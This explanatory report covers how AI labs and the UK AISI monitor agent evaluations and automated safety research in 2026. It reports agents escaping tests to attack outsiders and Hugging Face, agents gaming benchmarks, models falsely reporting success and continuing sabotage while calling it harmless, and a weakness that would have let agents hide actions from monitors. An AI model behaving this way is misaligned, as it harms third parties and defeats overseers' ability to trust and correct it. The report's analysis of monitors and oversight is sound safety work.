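An evaluator inside a company can object to a bad decision only if someone has noticed what the agents are doing. Large test programmes produce far more transcripts than people can read. Anthropic's review of its hacking tests covered 141,006 runs. At ten minutes a transcript, one person would need nearly twelve working years to read them all. Ten minutes is a low estimate, since a run may have lasted ten hours or more. At an hour each, the transcripts would take about 70 working years.

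### The arithmetic of review

Evaluators can have a monitoring program read the transcripts first and send only the suspicious ones to human reviewers. Suppose six of the 141,006 runs are bad, as Anthropic's first review found, and the monitor catches nearly all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers would then open about 1,410 harmless transcripts, or roughly 235 for every bad one.

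A second stage of review can reduce that work. If it correctly dismisses 95% of the false alarms, about 76 transcripts remain. The times below are for one person working 40 hours a week.

| Stage | Transcripts left to read | At ten minutes each | At one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 141,006 | Nearly 12 years | About 70 years |
| After one monitor | About 1,416 | 6 weeks | 35 weeks |
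| After a second stage | About 76 | A day and a half | 2 weeks |

The second stage also makes mistakes. If it wrongly dismisses one true alarm in ten, it has about a 47% chance of dismissing at least one of the six bad runs.

An alarm from a live test needs an immediate response, whereas a review of old transcripts can wait. At the same 1% rate, a batch of 5,000 runs over three days would produce about 50 false alarms, or one every hour and a half. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time staff, without allowing for holidays. Companies do not always provide this cover. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts reached human responders only in office hours.

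Reading a random sample takes less work but is nearly useless for finding rare events. According to Diario TI, Anthropic reviewed 0.2% of a portion of its internal traffic, and that portion included the incidents in its hacking tests. At that rate, the chance of picking at least one of six bad runs is about 1.2%.

### Layers of monitoring

Evaluators therefore combine several methods, starting with limits that reduce how much anyone has to judge. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring.

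| Layer | What it catches | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits, such as a closed network | Any action the limit forbids, if it works as intended | Before the action takes effect |
| Alarms on network traffic | Unexpected connections or data leaving | Usually after contact has begun |
| A model reading actions live | Actions that the network allows but the task does not | Before the action, or up to the next check |
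| Automated scanning after the run | Cheating, faulty tasks and missed violations | Hours to months |
| Human review of flagged runs | Mistakes by the automated layers | Minutes if someone is on duty, otherwise days |
| Authority to stop the run | Nothing itself, but it prevents further harm | As long as the decision takes |

Operators can set hard limits without judging an agent's intentions. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes American guidance of 16 October 2026 that starts with such limits. The guidance advises operators to give each agent only the information and tools its task requires, to send all network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict list of permitted destinations, and to use each machine for only one test where possible. Operators still need alarms because hard limits can fail without anyone noticing, as the open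 internet connection in Irregular's tests showed.

Network alarms work best when normal traffic is predictable. The same guidance suggests placing canaries, decoys that no agent should be able to reach, so that any contact with one reveals a breach. Alarms are less useful when an agent misuses a connection it is allowed to use. In AISI's July incident, agents acted against outsiders through websites that a programmer might routinely visit, and no alarm went off for three days.

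A model that reads the agent's actions can catch this kind of misuse. Anthropic built a live classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

Blocking can prevent the first harmful act, but it requires very few false alarms. If an agent takes 500 actions and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, about 39% of harmless runs will end early. Keeping that figure to 1% would require no more than one false alarm in about 50,000 actions. These figures assume the errors are independent. If the false alarms come from a tool that the agent uses constantly, many runs of the same task could fail together.

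OpenAI reviews behaviour in stages so that it can use more computing power on suspicious cases. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system, which OpenAI expanded after the attack on Hugging Face. Small classifiers called activation probes first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little, and also sends a random 5% of unflagged cases to the next stage to check what the probes miss. There, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, another automated check then compares the transcript with network records before alerting a person.

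OpenAI sends frontier training runs and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, directly to the reviewer model without using the probes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking*, that model checks the work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. Because an agent can do a lot in one turn, OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes.

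OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running during the July evaluation. It later replayed the recorded events through the new system and found that the system would have alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first got out, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of failure, because OpenAI had already studied the incident and ran the replay itself.

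A real case in September is better evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitors did not stop the model from getting online, and one detection does not show how often they would catch such an event.

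Fast detection is useful only if the person who receives the alert can stop the run. OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert, whereas AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of their alert. The American guidance advises operators to decide in advance when to shut agents down, including when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Otherwise, operators could mistake a broken monitor for one that has found no problems. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

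### What AISI changed by October 2026

After the July incident, AISI committed to making three changes before resuming its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced that it had made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

The first concerned internet access. Staff must now justify giving a test internet access rather than granting it by default, and AISI planned finer network controls that would keep its cyber ranges as realistic as possible. These controls also make monitoring easier, since a monitor has fewer permitted actions to interpret.

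AISI also introduced monitoring that follows an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task. Its general security monitoring was not designed to do this.

Finally, AISI changed how it designs the tests. It now assumes that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and limits in advance how far the model could get. It also added checks that the instructions are correct and that the intended route leads to a solution. Mistakes in both had contributed to the July incident, so these checks should leave fewer violations for monitors to catch.

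AISI describes this as the first phase and has resumed most, but not all, of its evaluations. By August, it had also begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and was discussing an independent review with METR. The audit matters because the new live monitor cannot check runs that ended before AISI installed it.

Anthropic set similar rules for its outside testers at the end of August. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the testers must use hardened sandboxes without internet access, monitor runs continuously and check whether any tasks are impossible. Before a test, the model searches the environment for flaws under close human supervision. This may expose a gap the engineers missed, but it also lets a capable model look for ways out, so the supervision has to work before anyone knows whether the sandbox is secure.

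### Reading transcripts after the run

Evaluators usually report how often a model succeeds. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that an average success rate can hide important differences between runs. An agent may fail because it lacks a skill, refuses the task or has a broken tool, and it may succeed by cheating. A reader can tell these cases apart from the transcripts, but AISI's tests produce thousands of them.

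Inspect Scout is an open-source tool that AISI built with Meridian Labs to search transcripts in bulk. It runs scanners, each of which takes part of a transcript and turns it into a simple result, such as whether the agent refused the task. Other ready-made scanners look for signs that a model knows it is in a test, or for attempts to use tools that do not exist. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes seven steps for using the tool. An evaluator who wanted to know whether agents had contacted people outside a test could follow them like this:

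1. Define the purpose, which is to find out whether any agent acted on outsiders.
2. Gather the transcripts in one database and remove personal data.
3. Read several by hand, including long and short runs, and successes and failures.
4. Turn the broad question into a concrete signal, such as a message to an account that does not belong to the test.
5. Build a scanner for that signal and choose which part of the transcript it reads, such as the agent's reasoning or its use of tools.
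6. Check a sample of the results against human judgements.
7. Investigate the cases the scanner found, or use the results for statistical analysis.

Checking the scanner against human judgements is essential because it can produce clear results while measuring the wrong thing. One person can confirm whether code runs, but people may reasonably disagree about whether an action was harmful, so AISI recommends using several reviewers for such judgements. The sample should also include transcripts that the scanner didn't flag, because reading only the flagged ones wouldn't reveal what it missed.

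Reviewers still need to be able to trace a scanner's result back to what the agent did. In October 2026 AISI introduced Transect, another open-source tool, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a 2026 conference talk listed by ICML, proposes a similar division of labour, in which experts define what counts as success and which milestones matter, and automated scanners then collect the evidence for them to review.

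Scanners find faults in the tests as well as in the models. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, by the US testing centre CAISI, describes using AI tools to find and correct cases in which agents cheated. CAISI expects such tools to become more useful as agents work on longer tasks.

Evaluators also need to know how they ran each test. If they discover a faulty setting months later, transcripts alone may not show which runs it affected. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every evaluation should leave a record that would let a customer identify the affected runs. In software operations, such a record covers the version that ran, its configuration, who approved it and what changed. Keeping it takes little work compared with repeating thousands of runs.

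### How reliable are models as judges?

All these savings depend on one model being able to judge another. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this by nine members of an international network of AI institutes and government offices. Two models acted as agents on tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were harmful requests. Others were innocent but contained a hidden malicious instruction or an opportunity to leak a secret by accident. The tools were simulated, so no real money could be moved.

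Two other models judged each agent's reasoning, use of tools and final answer. One was a large closed model, and the other was a smaller open model that, according to its developer, supported only English. People then made their own judgements, and Seah and colleagues calculated a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which a person and a model disagreed about whether the agent had passed.

The discrepancy rate can make a judge look more reliable than it is. The human reviewers could see the models' verdicts, which may have influenced their own. Seah and colleagues left out cases that people found impossible to assess, and counted a person and a model as agreeing when both failed an agent, even if their reasons differed. The measure also combines missed violations with false alarms. If one run in 100 is bad, a judge that passes every run disagrees with people 1% of the time but misses every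 violation. Evaluators looking for rare violations need to measure the two kinds of error separately.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it also received GPT-6 Astra's full written reasoning.

Neither the number of records nor the reason for the difference is public, so the figures may not apply to other monitors. Exame also cites tests in which reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. Evaluators should test their own monitor with and without the reasoning, since the extra information may not improve it.

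AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Two monitors that each miss 19% of violations would together miss about 4% if their errors were unrelated, but could miss 19% if they failed on the same cases. Using a different developer's model may help, but OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI models. AISI said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

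*Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* likewise treats human judgement as the most reliable check on new kinds of cheating, because its developers found model-based monitors fragile. Their tool compares the behaviour of different models and highlights what one does unusually often, so reviewers know where to start. This may reveal problems that nobody has written a scanner for, but it would not help much if every model misbehaved in the same way.

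Agents can also evade monitors, so monitors need to be tested against deliberate attempts to defeat them as well as ordinary mistakes. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic.

### What clean runs can prove

Suppose that a thorough review finds no violations. The runs may still say little about rare ones. If the chance of a violation in each run is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is:

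(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small values of *p*, it is close to:

*p* = 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than this bound, a clean set of runs would occur less than 5% of the time.

After 122 clean runs, the size of AISI's July test, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. After 5,000 clean runs, it could still be as high as about one in 1,700. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs. Those runs would cost about $50 million at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. Reading the transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person about 25 working years.

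Even this calculation assumes that the monitor catches every violation. If it catches only 49%, as in AISI's simulation with full reasoning, evaluators would need about 612,000 apparently clean runs to support the same conclusion.

The bound also applies to monitors. A monitor that catches all six known bad runs in a test could still miss up to about 39% of similar runs. This figure comes from the exact formula, since 3/*n* is inaccurate for such a small sample. Real violations are rare, so evaluators have to simulate them to test a monitor properly, but simulated violations may be easier to spot than real ones.

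Saving money on tests can conflict with finding rare failures. AISI's optstop tool ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. This is sensible for measuring how often a model completes a task. But if an evaluator stops after 200 runs without a violation, the true rate could still be 1.5%, which would mean about 75 violations in the next 5,000 runs.

The 3/*n* bound also requires the test runs to resemble the runs it is applied to. A new model, a harder task or a different tool can change the rate, so clean runs from last year's model do not establish a bound for a new one. Evaluation awareness causes a similar problem. Exame reports on an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real Codex sessions studied.

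When agents can communicate, their runs can't be assumed to be independent. In AISI's July test, later agents found and reused accounts and files left by an earlier agent, so one agent's violation made others more likely. At OpenAI, about 700 agents joined the same attack. If 300,000 runs took place in connected groups of 100, and each group behaved as a unit, evaluators would have only 3,000 independent trials. Even if they saw no violations in any of these trials, the failure rate could still be one group in 1,000, and a single failure could involve 100 agents.

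Separate sandboxes with no shared services help keep runs independent. Evaluators can also look for rare failures by simulating the conditions behind earlier ones, as AISI did with Astra in September. A few hundred such runs can reveal a weakness that might not appear in thousands of ordinary runs.

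## Can AI systems do this research themselves inside a confined environment?

Monitors and transcript scanners help people supervise tests that people designed. Some laboratories now also have AI systems do the research, from proposing a hypothesis and writing an attack or a fix to running the experiment and reporting the result. An error in that research may lead a developer to build a wrong conclusion into its next model, whereas a faulty monitor may miss a bad run.

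Several of these systems come from Anthropic's fellowship programme. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that repairs safety failures in language models with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They report that the agents outperformed human researchers.

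### Repairing ten known failures

A broader experiment followed in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. The behaviours included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Anthropic first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well.

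People chose the failures and the benchmarks that measured them, and set the rules. For each failure, four AI agents surveyed the published research. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. A monitor checked that the code did not use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posted the result where the other agents could build on it.

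Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method had closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which rewards methods that improve every benchmark. Closing 90%, 60% and 0% of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of zero.

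The best methods reduced all ten failures. Models trained with them also scored higher than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the methods may have weakened the models' general abilities. An automatic check rejected methods that clearly did so, but it could miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points.

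The isolation in this experiment protected the test from the agents but did little to protect the outside world. The operating system kept the final test data in an account that the agents could not read, and a separate evaluator returned only overall scores. The agents could search the web. When Chen and colleagues removed web access in one run on sycophancy, they detected no loss of performance, whereas removing the literature survey lowered it by nearly nine points. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that this kind of research could work in a sealed environment if staff supplied the papers beforehand.

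### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

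Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents, unlike the people, could revise their methods after seeing scores. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the top-scoring one would appear nearly eight points better than it was.

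The researchers interpret the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that began with a person's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents tried to imitate the benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the detected cheats became a reported method, but the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

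In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed safety training for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% in simulated conversations testing for the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Developers may therefore be able to use one model to help align a stronger successor, at least for failures they can already measure.

### Questions without a score

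Agents did much worse when no benchmark defined success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model is receiving data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, and further computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

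The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The original authors rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

Kirgis and colleagues trace the failures to poor judgement about what research is publishable, uncreative responses to problems, reluctance to abandon a failing approach, poor use of time and money, and neglect of earlier instructions. The agents dropped ambitious hypotheses after small, unconvincing tests and left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

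A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, but the sample is still only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they list as a possible bias.

Chen's and Kirgis's main experiments both used Opus 4.8 to do the research, so the choice of model does not explain the difference. Chen's agents received a score after each attempt, while Kirgis's had to judge whether they were getting closer to an answer.

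OpenAI's own records show that people still help with much shorter tasks. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) examined tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and found that, over six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of those that succeeded. An AI classifier judged whether a task succeeded, and the figure does not distinguish brief corrections from help without which the task would have failed. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and choose which results to pursue. A confined research system would therefore probably need a way for people to guide the agents during the work, as well as a way to collect the results.

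### What has to leave the environment

Confinement limits what an agent can do directly, but research is useful only if something leaves. Suppose agents in a sealed environment develop a new kind of safety training:

1. The agents test their method on a copy of a model, where mistakes affect nobody outside.
2. They produce code, training data and a report that recommends the method.
3. Staff check these files and take them out.
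4. The developer uses them to train a model for the public, or loosens another safeguard because the report concludes that the model is safe.

Once staff carry a hidden fault out of the sandbox, it can affect people the agents could never have reached themselves, even if the sandbox worked perfectly. Safety then depends on the check in step 3.

How well that check works depends on the kind of output. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, which require judgement. Most research outputs involve both.

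| Output | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Code for a repair | Whether it runs and passes its tests | Whether the tests cover the ways it could fail |
| Training data | Whether it contains benchmark questions or material from banned sources | What else a model might learn from it |
| An attack on a safeguard | Whether it works on a particular model | Who should receive it, and when |
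| A benchmark result | Whether another run gives a similar score | Whether the benchmark measures the real problem |
| A conclusion about safety | Whether its figures match the data | Whether the evidence is strong enough |

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) argues that a successful check of AI-produced research certifies the item checked, which may not be the claim the author made. The paper recommends recording whether each claim rests on a formal proof, a computation or no check. Such a record would help staff decide which files a person should review before they leave the confined environment.

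Ordinary carelessness is easier to catch. In one of Kirgis's runs, an agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. A program can search outgoing files for such secrets.

### How a wrong result could pass

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue that automated safety research could mislead developers even if no agent tried to sabotage it. Researchers cannot safely release a powerful model just to see whether it causes serious harm, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. An agent might find a training method that raises a model's honesty score by making the model better at recognising the test. The code would work, the score would be repeatable and the report could be convincing, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model had become more honest.

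Human reviewers may not catch an agent's mistakes. Developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages the errors that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent naming a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

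Current models misreport their work under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

Combining many results can add another error. Suppose that each of ten studies has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, so many agreeing reports may be much weaker evidence than they seem.

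An agent could also introduce errors deliberately. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), a team playing the saboteur could interfere at any stage, from designing an experiment to presenting its results. Auditors struggled to detect the sabotage even with transcripts of the whole project.

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which AISI published in April 2026, tested four Claude models in 297 scenarios that simulated jobs as research agents inside AI companies. In one part, the models carried out complete tasks with opportunities for sabotage. In the other, they took over work in which an earlier agent had already begun to sabotage the research.

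AISI found no case in which a model started sabotage on its own. When sabotage was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued after earlier reasoning about sabotage, its own reasoning also discussed sabotage but it presented the work as harmless. The figure was 5–8% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

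The two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused to help with safety research. In an earlier round, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Refusals slow the work, but researchers can at least see them.

No model sabotaged work unprompted, which is reassuring but limited evidence. All four models could tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they would in real use. Even 297 independent runs without sabotage would be compatible with a sabotage rate of about 1%. The continuation results matter most for teams of agents that share their work, as Chen's did, because one agent can build on another's bad code.

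### More attacks than people can sort

Automated robustness research poses a further problem because every success is a working attack. Failed attempts may contain parts an attacker could use, and even describing a repair can reveal the weakness it fixes.

Each of Chen's five-agent teams produced roughly 150 scored methods in at most two days. If a similar team produced 150 attacks, and one person needed two hours to decide who should see each of them, the decisions would take 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. In that time, the agents could produce thousands more attacks. Some decisions would take much longer, such as those on attacks that work against several companies' models.

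Researchers already face a milder version of this backlog. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that its agents produced work faster than people could review it. It also describes ScientistTwo, a system that generated 86 papers, of which human reviewers read 33. A backlog of attacks is more dangerous than one of ordinary papers, which do little harm while unread, because the attacks are worth stealing and some may exploit flaws that nobody has begun to repair.

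Keeping everything inside by default prevents a hurried release, but it also stops warnings from reaching defenders. Reviewers could save time by grouping similar attacks and deciding on each group together. Chen's results suggest this might help, since 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. But one unusual attack could be far more harmful than the rest of its group. Evaluators could also give a program authority to withhold material but not to release it, so that its mistakes cause delays instead of leaks.

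The surest way to control the backlog is to limit how much the agents produce. A team could set its agents to stop after finding a few examples of a weakness, then resume once someone has dealt with them. This gives up some of the speed of automation, but a developer who has not yet read the first attacks gains little from more attacks on the same weakness.

### Checking results before release

The evidence that AI systems can do this research is strongest for narrow tasks. Chen's agents had a measurable target, a fixed budget and a short list of forbidden methods, which also made their work easier to confine. But someone still has to judge whether the benchmark represents the danger. When Chen's agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to new tests. This approach does not cover failures that nobody has measured yet.

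Automatic checks suit code and numerical results. They can run on every output, and agents can repeat calculations that people rarely have time to redo. AI reviewers are less proven at judging quality. In their self-reviews, the agents never accepted Kirgis's papers. This matched the human verdict, but a reviewer that rejected every paper would have matched it too.

Experts can check more of the work that matters if they choose what to read by its consequences instead of at random. Reading the top three of Chen's methods for each of the ten failures would take only 30 reviews and cover the methods most likely to be used. Only one of the 39 detected cheats had ranked in the top three. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) similarly reports sending only one AI-generated paper for outside review, after correcting unsupported claims and incomplete credit to earlier work.

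*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 103 teams checked whether published research could be reproduced. Teams without AI scored 94%, teams that used AI as an assistant scored 91%, and teams led by AI scored about 37%. This suggests that experts should lead such checks, with AI assisting them, though the result may not hold for newer models or for safety research.

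Having a different model repeat the work is a good way to catch lucky results and simple mistakes. It would expose most of the cheating that Chen's monitor found, because a fresh run seldom reproduces a lucky score. It is much less likely to catch a wrong assumption that both models share. Kirgis's second model came from another company and still failed in similar ways, so two models can agree for the same bad reason. Asking the second model to design its own experiment, without seeing the first one's method, would be a stronger test than rerunning the same code.

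Releasing results in stages limits the damage from errors that survive these checks, because people can look for problems at each stage before more depends on the result. A developer could try a new training method on a small model, then on a larger one inside the confined environment, and then on a model that only a few staff can use. Attacks could be shared through coordinated disclosure.

Stages help less with a conclusion such as "this model will not deceive its developers". Bowkis and colleagues warn that an error in such a conclusion might appear only after release, when it could already be catastrophic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that AI review cannot replace human understanding unless a strong safety case shows that the review is adequate. It proposes testing whether staff understand the systems they oversee, but notes that they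 might cram for the test or get AI tools to supply the answers. Such audits would slow the research but could reveal that nobody at the company can explain why a result should be trusted.

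## Who decides how tightly a study is confined, and when it may resume?

At most AI companies, several groups share the decision. The research team chooses a test's tools and network settings, while security staff maintain the underlying systems and respond to alarms. Senior managers approve major training runs and releases under a safety framework, a published document on how the company will handle severe risks. When an outside evaluator runs the test, the two organisations divide the work by contract.

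The frameworks mainly govern decisions about whole models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, lists similar bodies at other companies. Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

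Bodies like these do not usually set the network rules for a single test. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The company first gave that rating in September 2026, so the requirement did not apply to the hacking evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June the staff on call decided to let that evaluation continue.

Contracts can leave a similar gap, as Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access showed. Anthropic has since approached the repairs as if it alone were responsible, and has promised to check its suppliers more rigorously. This approach is sensible because two organisations that share responsibility can each assume the other has checked.

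### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

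Containment measures belong to a group of criteria called risk treatment, on which the median was 21%. Stelling and colleagues define these measures as security controls that stop people from stealing a model or the model from copying itself out. Confining a test takes more than this, because an agent with internet access can act against strangers without breaking out, as AISI's agents did. A company could therefore do well on containment by this definition and still leave a hacking agent connected to the internet.

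Most of the frameworks also left it unclear who had the final say or a veto, and used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including a pause in development. Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse than its score.

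### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each paused some work after their incidents. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might reach the Critical level | Research use of leading models that could run code or reach the internet; later, reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning; longer for some other work | Each type of work had to meet new security rules |
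| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Repairs after an attack by OpenAI's own agents; no live internet |
| Anthropic, July–August | Transcripts showing possible internet access | All cyber evaluations, and some higher-risk training environments | Until about the end of August for outside tests | Hardened, offline sandboxes and continuous monitoring |
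| AISI, July–October | Agents acting against outsiders | The highest-risk cyber evaluations | About two months | Tighter internet access, live monitoring and better test design |

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations during its summer pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned run waited until 28 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that staff examined each type of research separately before letting it resume.

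OpenAI had recently made a smaller pause for a different reason, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that earlier tests had missed. The company stopped access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited use. Making these steps a condition for restarting is useful because it requires evidence about the problem that caused the pause.

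The September pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that before training resumed, staff repaired the weaknesses that OpenAI's own agents had found and improved the monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI reported that it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out other routes.

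OpenAI decided when to resume its own training, just as Anthropic and AISI decided when to resume their tests. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

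### From "continue" to "stop" as the default

Under OpenAI's August rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is the most important change to the company's decision-making. In June, staff let the run continue when they were unsure. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

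This could still be too slow. OpenAI allowed up to 30 minutes for the alert itself, so an agent might have an hour before anyone paused it.

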